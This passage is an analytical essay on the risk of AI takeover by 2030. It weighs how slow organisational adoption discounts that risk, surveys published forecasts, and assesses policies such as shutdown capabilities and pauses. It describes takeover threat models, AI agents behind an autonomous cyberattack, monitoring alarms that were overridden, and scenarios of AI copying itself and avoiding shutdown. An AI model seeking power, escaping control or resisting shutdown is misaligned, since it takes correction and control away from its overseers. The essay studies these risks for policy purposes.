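Slow adoption gives people time to learn from small failures. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices fell sharply within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new limits, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far. If automated systems had also run pensions and bank payments, the same failure might have done much more damage before anyone could add such limits.

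People don't always learn, though. Torreggiani and colleagues give the example of steam engine owners, who opposed regulation by arguing that the technology was changing too fast for it. Boilers still often exploded and killed people at the start of the 20th century. These explosions were hard to miss, so visible failures aren't enough, and somebody also needs the authority to make the owners change.

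The reaction to Mythos is more encouraging. Many businesses began changing how they handle software flaws as soon as Anthropic described the model in April, and within six months the changes were widespread, though uneven, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026).

Another advantage of slow adoption is variety. Imagine 100 electricity companies that each have a 5% chance of falling to a particular attack. If they all use different systems and the chances are independent, about 5 will fall, and the chance of losing more than half is practically zero. If they all use the same AI system, there is a 5% chance of losing all 100. The average loss is the same, but only the shared system could give an attacker control of the whole country's electricity.

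Slow adoption preserves this variety only if the old systems differ. Many small waterworks may use the same ageing equipment with the same unpatched flaw. Organisations also share suppliers, and Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% on the year before.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is partly an argument for such spread-out defences. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which here means keeping dangerous AI models away from most people. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made powerful models cheap to train could defeat it. Resilience doesn't depend on where the danger comes from. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous order by screening, whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Many of these measures would also work against an AI system acting for itself.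 If engineers can run a power station by hand, it is harder for a person or an AI that has broken into its computers to hold it hostage.

But resilience takes money and coordination, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe governments' record on it as "underwhelming". Legislators have to pass laws and provide funds, and agencies have to work together and warn the organisations at risk. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think the American federal government is good at these things. For example, DEF CON Franklin, a civil-society project, was seeking charitable grants in August to protect rural water systems. Its founder said the federal government would eventually have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). Britain has put £210 million into its plan to protect public services.

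### When slowness helps on balance

Inertia delays both the handover of power to AI systems and the adoption of defences. It lowers the overall risk if the first delay prevents more harm than the second causes. Let *H* and *B* be two risks without inertia, where *H* is the risk of a takeover in which organisations hand power to AI systems and *B* is the risk of one that begins with break-ins. Nobody has measured how inertia affects either risk, but suppose for illustration that it halves *H* and raises *B* by a quarter. The total then falls only if *H* is more than half of *B*, so inertia could increase the overall risk if break-ins are the main danger.

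The balance also depends on which organisations are slow. Those with the most power to hand over, such as armies and AI companies, have been among the fastest to adopt AI, and it would help if they were at least as cautious as the average firm. It also helps if organisations report small failures soon enough for others to act on them, but in 2026 OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

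Most promisingly, organisations can be slow to hand decisions to AI but quick to fix software flaws. A British council might take ten years to let an AI system decide who gets housing, and still fix a flaw in its website within 8 days of an alert. This combination keeps most of the protection that slow change offers and removes much of the harm, but somebody has to pay for the alerts and make sure the council acts on them.

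## How large the discount is, and whether it justifies waiting

Whether such safeguards are worth paying for now depends partly on how likely a takeover is by the end of 2030, and hardly anyone has published a probability for that. Most estimates cover the period to 2070 or 2100, and many are for extinction or mass death rather than takeover. AI systems could take over without killing anyone, and a terrorist could use AI to kill millions of people without any AI gaining power.

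### The published estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. Two of these were an AI catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction caused by AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance by 2030 at 0.01% for a catastrophe and 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction.

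Those medians don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, superforecasters' answers for extinction by 2030 ranged from 0 to 21.9%. Among 80 people, a single answer of 21.9% raises the average by 0.27 percentage points, more than 2,700 times the median.

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is more directly about takeover. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people could build AI systems able to plan and act strategically at a high level, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He then gave a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build, 65% that some deployed systems would seek power in very damaging ways, and 40% that this would permanently disempower nearly everyone. The product is 5.4%, and his sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, lowers it to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate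 to more than 10%.

Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters, asked its members directly about takeover, and only 13 took part. According to a reader's comment on the same summary, they gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe happens before advanced AI arrives.

The newest statements come from people inside the industry. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI eliminating all humans in the next decade. It also reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". It gives no dates for the last two estimates, so they don't help much with the period to 2030. Amodei has also said that a swarm of agents could take over the entire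 internet within 6 to 12 months if capabilities keep accelerating without enough safeguards. This is a near-term claim about something like a takeover, but he gave no probability.

| Who (date of estimate) | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | AI catastrophe | by 2030 | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction from AI | by 2030 | 0.0001% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | AI catastrophe | by 2100 | 2.13% |
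| AI experts (2022) | AI catastrophe | by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction from AI | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (2022) | Extinction from AI | by 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | by 2070 | 5.4% |
| Samotsvety (2022) | Misaligned AI takes over | by 2100 | 25% |
| Hubinger (2026) | AI eliminates all humans | within ten years | over 10% |

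None of these figures is a probability of takeover by 2030. If Samotsvety's 25% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, about 1.3% would fall between 2027 and 2030. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over his decade, about 4% would fall in those four years. But neither said the risk was even, and if it grows as AI improves, less of it falls in the early years.

People who work at AI companies know more about unreleased models than superforecasters do. Those who speak in public may also be more worried than average, since worried people have more reason to speak. Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic before accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", so it is not very convincing to dismiss his warning as marketing, as some critics do with warnings from AI company staff.

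### Why forecasters disagree

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated why thoughtful people give such different estimates of AI risk. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is wider than it would be between two random groups of experts.

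An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, keeps either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left most people alive and reasonably well off would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe during the project by moving some of that probability to takeover.

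The study didn't measure how much of the gap comes from slow change or capability limits, but its figures allow some rough estimates. Doubts about whether AI will ever be capable enough explain very little of the gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The possibility that people would choose not to use such AI doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, against 4% for the concerned group. That leaves the sceptics with about a 70% chance of wide deployment, which would have been 86% if they had accepted the concerned group's 4%. Raising their estimate of catastrophe in proportion takes it from 0.12% to about 0.15%, still far below the concerned group's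 20%. This calculation doesn't account for deployment that is slow but still finishes before 2100.

Timing matters much more. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the death of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
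| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap shrinks by nearly two thirds, from 27 percentage points before 2100 to 10 over the whole thousand years. (The sceptics' periods add up to more than their total because each figure is a separate median.) Most of the disagreement about these outcomes therefore seems to be about timing, partly because the sceptics expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and partly because they believe it would need much better robots. But timing also includes how long an AI system would take to become misaligned and then do the harm, so two thirds is too high an estimate for the effect of inertia and capability limits alone.

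The 2022 tournament allows a more direct estimate of the discount. Its superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, but raised it to at least 1.5% when they assumed that AI would match human labour or transform the economy by 2070. Their doubts about capability had therefore lowered the estimate by at least 75%. The same calculation for Carlsmith gives a discount of only 35%, because he thought it fairly likely that people could build the relevant systems by 2070. The superforecasters were asked about a more demanding kind of AI and gave it a 13% chance.

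That 75% deserves less trust now than in 2022. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. A superforecaster who updated on this alone would expect capable AI sooner and should move their estimate of extinction some way towards 1.5%. But being wrong about the date of a maths medal doesn't mean they were wrong about how AI would behave.

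Much of the remaining gap is unrelated to speed. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. The sceptics saw no strong reason to expect AI systems to develop goals that would lead them to kill everyone. They also thought that killing everyone would be very hard, even for an AI that wanted to. Their median rose to 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity, compared with 32% for the concerned group. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors is a good reason to think extinction unlikely, but it is hardly relevant to takeover, since an AI system could hold power over people without killing them. Using the sceptics' 0.12% as an estimate of takeover risk would therefore include a discount that doesn't apply.

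### How much inertia can remove

Nobody has measured the discount for takeover by 2030, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk would be 4% if organisations changed quickly. Of that, 3 percentage points come from takeovers that need wide adoption of AI, and 1 point comes from takeovers that don't, such as those that start with break-ins. If inertia removes 80% of the first part and none of the second, the total risk falls to 1.6%, a discount of 60%.

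If only 1 point needs wide adoption and 3 points don't, the same inertia leaves 0.2 plus 3, or 3.2%, a discount of 20%. Organisations are exactly as slow in both cases. If *w* is the share of the risk that needs wide adoption and *r* is the share of that part which inertia removes, the discount is

$$D = w \times r$$

The discount could not exceed *w* even if inertia prevented every takeover that needs wide adoption. Better surveys of how many firms use AI would improve an estimate of *r* but would provide almost no information about *w*.

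Slow organisations are also slow to repair their defences, and capability limits can lower both parts of the risk. The table adds each effect separately to the original example.

| Assumption | 3 of 4 points need wide adoption | 1 of 4 points needs wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia removes 80% of the part that needs adoption | 1.6% left (discount 60%) | 3.2% left (discount 20%) |
| Inertia also raises the other part by a quarter | 1.85% left (discount 54%) | 3.95% left (discount 1%) |
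| Inertia as in the first row, and capability limits halve both parts | 0.8% left (discount 80%) | 1.6% left (discount 60%) |

In the right-hand column, slow repairs cancel nearly all the benefit of slow adoption. Capability limits are more dependable because, while they last, they lower the risk however a takeover would happen.

The right value of *w* depends on whose risk estimate someone is discounting. Little of the risk that Alexander and the AI Futures Project describe depends on ordinary firms, so those firms' slowness justifies only a small discount. If a forecaster instead imagines AI agents gradually taking over purchasing and payments across the economy, *w* might be close to 1, and a discount of 60% or more would be reasonable.

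The discount is also easy to count twice, by lowering an estimate that already includes it. The superforecasters and sceptics allowed for slow deployment in their numbers, and Carlsmith's first premise allows for the chance that AI won't be capable enough.

### What a delay does to the total

The second example is also invented, and it starts with a takeover risk of 1% a year. If this risk begins in 2027, the chance of a takeover by the end of 2030 is

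$$1 - 0.99^{4} = 3.9\%$$

At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of AI takeover by the end of 2050 is 21.4%. If capability limits and slow organisations hold the risk at zero until 2032, and it then returns to 1% a year, the chance by the end of 2030 is 0%, a discount of 100%. The chance by the end of 2050 is still 17.4%, so the delay removes less than a fifth of the longer-term risk.

Someone who cares only about the next four years could reasonably ignore the risk in the second case, but the parent of a newborn could not, because the child would be about 24 in 2050.

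The extra five years are more valuable if people use them to improve safeguards. If those improvements halve the yearly risk that begins in 2032, the chance of a takeover by the end of 2050 falls to 9.1%. In this example, the delay alone lowers that chance by 4 percentage points, and the safeguards lower it by another 8. A person who treats the delay as a reason not to work on safeguards gives up the larger reduction.

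Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification, because the risk might rise as AI improves or fall to almost nothing once researchers learn to build reliable systems. If takeover is likely only during a short dangerous period, delaying that period from 2029 to 2034 reduces the total risk only to the extent that people are better prepared by then.

### Whether the true risk might be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on numbers like these at all. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but might be able to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. They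 see nuclear war differently. When an analyst puts the chance of one in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about how events will turn out, and more observation won't remove it.

Their first argument against using probabilities of AI catastrophe is that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no precise model, so they rely on personal judgement. A car insurer, by contrast, can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Rosenberg and colleagues' results support this criticism. After two months of discussing the same arguments, the sceptics still gave answers ranging from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group from 2.4% to 55%.

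A cost-benefit calculation also requires an estimate of a policy's effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is uncertain even whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. For example, limiting access to powerful models might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make one more likely by depriving defenders of tools. They also cite the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

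Alexander rejects this distinction between the two kinds of risk. Nuclear war also depends on facts that nobody outside a few governments knows, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon. Forecasters disagree about it too. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. He also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

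His other reply is that even if the line did hold, setting speculative risks aside would be dangerous. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought the very bad scenarios unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why, because the world doesn't usually change that fast. The AI sceptics' reasoning resembles the second group's. Alexander concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. He asks only that people who are very uncertain about a danger don't act as if they were certain there was none.

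Alexander is right that the difference is one of degree, but it still matters for deciding what to do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The overall probability is 2%. For someone who has to decide today, this is no different from an ordinary 2% risk. But if a year of research could show which case is true, it might be sensible to do the research before paying for an expensive safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund such research and to monitor how people use AI. Doing research first works well in cases like their asteroid example, where astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and needed far less time to rule it out.

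The claim that slow organisations make takeover unlikely is also a probability estimate, and it has no better basis in past events than Hubinger's 10%. Someone who thinks that nobody can estimate the risk can consistently refuse to base policy on a high estimate, but they can't then claim that inertia has made the risk low enough to ignore.

### Noticing in time

A person might accept a large discount and still want to start work on safeguards now, because safeguards take time to build. Let *L* be the number of years from now until the capability limits end, *N* the number of years until people notice that they are ending and agree to act, and *R* the number of years it then takes to prepare. Waiting is safe only if

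$$N + R < L$$

If the limits last five years and preparation takes three, people have two years to notice the danger and agree to prepare. They need to ask how confident they are that the warning would come early enough, even if they don't think a takeover is likely before 2031.

We can get a rough idea of *R* from Britain's service for finding flaws in public bodies' computers, the Pentagon's approval process for new software, and the American law on reporting cyber incidents.

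| Type of safeguard | Time needed | Latest start if limits end in January 2029 | Latest start if limits end in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service like Britain's | 13 months | December 2027 | December 2029 |
| New monitoring software at the Pentagon | 18 months | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| A reporting law like the American one | at least 4 years | January 2025 | January 2027 |

Even if the limits last until 2031, work on a law that takes as long as the American one would have to start almost immediately. Britain's service could be delayed by three years, though having it sooner would help against ordinary criminals. Legislators and officials might act much faster in an emergency, but rules written in a hurry are more likely to be bad.

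People also disagree about what would count as noticing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would change their estimates if METR or a similar group found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, or to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. A plan to act only once sceptics are alarmed might therefore delay action for a very long time.

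One of the signs that participants discussed has arguably appeared already. They considered whether a developer would try to disable one of its own AI systems that had cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system sought power. Autonomous cyberattacks counted as seeking power. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped all use of the research model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, although whether the agents were seeking power is open to dispute. The sceptics had rated this question among the most informative, but by the researchers' measure it gave the median sceptic only 0.04% of the information that a perfect question would, so a positive answer probably wouldn't have changed many of their minds.

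The sceptics might be willing to act without changing their minds much, so agreement to act may come sooner than agreement about the probability. Many of them regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk high. One thought policymakers should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed about how dangerous AI was, but both groups considered it a priority for more resources.

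There is also some evidence that society responds to warnings. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023 because, after OpenAI released GPT-4, politicians and the public took AI risk more seriously than the participants had expected. The response in 2026 has been mixed. In late July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow development, and The Straits Times reports that members of Congress have proposed new laws. But President Trump rejected new guardrails on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

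Amodei's own proposal is a form of waiting, in which developers would continue until their models approached capabilities they considered dangerous, then slow down or stop until the safeguards were good enough. This avoids stopping too early, but it works only if the tests detect those capabilities in advance and the companies actually stop. In June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its agents, but the staff on call let the test continue.

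Alexander thinks preparing would be worthwhile even if transformative AI were 25 or 50 years away. He gives the example of nuclear power, which could have made a major difference to climate change if countries had expanded it decades ago, but could now take decades to build up. He accepts that preparing helps less when the danger is further away, because distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent.

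### The cost of acting too early

Early action can waste money or make people less safe. Safeguards designed for the AI of 2026 may not suit the AI of 2031, and engineers who build safeguards later will know more about the systems they are trying to control. A developer that switches off a useful model stops hospitals and software companies from using it to find their own security flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how early rules can go wrong. A law might classify all AI in insurance as high-risk, although reading a scanned form is much less dangerous than deciding who gets cover. It might treat every decision without a person in the loop as fully automated, which would discourage companies from inventing better ways to supervise AI. Rules aimed at today's model developers might give them duties they can't carry out, because they don't know how every customer will use their models.

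Restricting powerful models to a few companies is meant to prevent a takeover, but it has other drawbacks. It reduces competition, and only those companies' employees can then study the models closely enough to do some kinds of safety research. It could also leave many products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw affects them all. In the 2000s, worms spread widely through Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran it. The same lack of variety would help an AI system that was trying to take over.

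Alexander replies that hardly any safety groups want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone. He expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open developers do, and would be happy to focus on the companies. He also thinks international agreements to slow down could reduce the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. He answers the objection about open models better than the one about badly written rules, which could affect companies just as much.

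Warnings that turn out to be wrong also do harm. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and development continued. If governments impose an expensive pause in 2027 and nothing dangerous appears by 2031, they may find it harder to get support for another pause when they need one.

The discount affects how much of this cost is worth accepting. Suppose a safeguard would prevent one in ten takeovers. It would reduce a 4% risk by 0.4 percentage points and a 1.6% risk by 0.16. If the safeguard is worth up to $10 billion to a government at the higher risk, it is worth up to $4 billion at the lower one. A 60% discount therefore rules out the safeguard if it costs between $4 billion and $10 billion, but not if it costs less. If it costs $100 million, only a discount of more than 99% would rule it out.

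Two bills before Congress in September illustrate the difference. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want developers of advanced AI to keep the technical ability to turn their models off, and want to let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a threat emerged. In July, OpenAI took nine days to be sure it had stopped everything, so developers probably need to work on this ability in advance. Keeping it would burden them relatively little if no threat ever came. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety limits, and to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence. If the sceptics are right, the losses from that would be enormous, so its supporters need much better evidence that the danger is close.

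Narayanan and Kapoor describe some measures as "no regret" policies, because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, a duty to report harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. Alexander's group supports several of them. Some of these measures are fairly cheap but slow to prepare because they need legislation, so even a large discount gives little reason to put them off. Early warning systems also help people notice sooner that the limits are ending, which gives them longer to decide whether the expensive measures are necessary.
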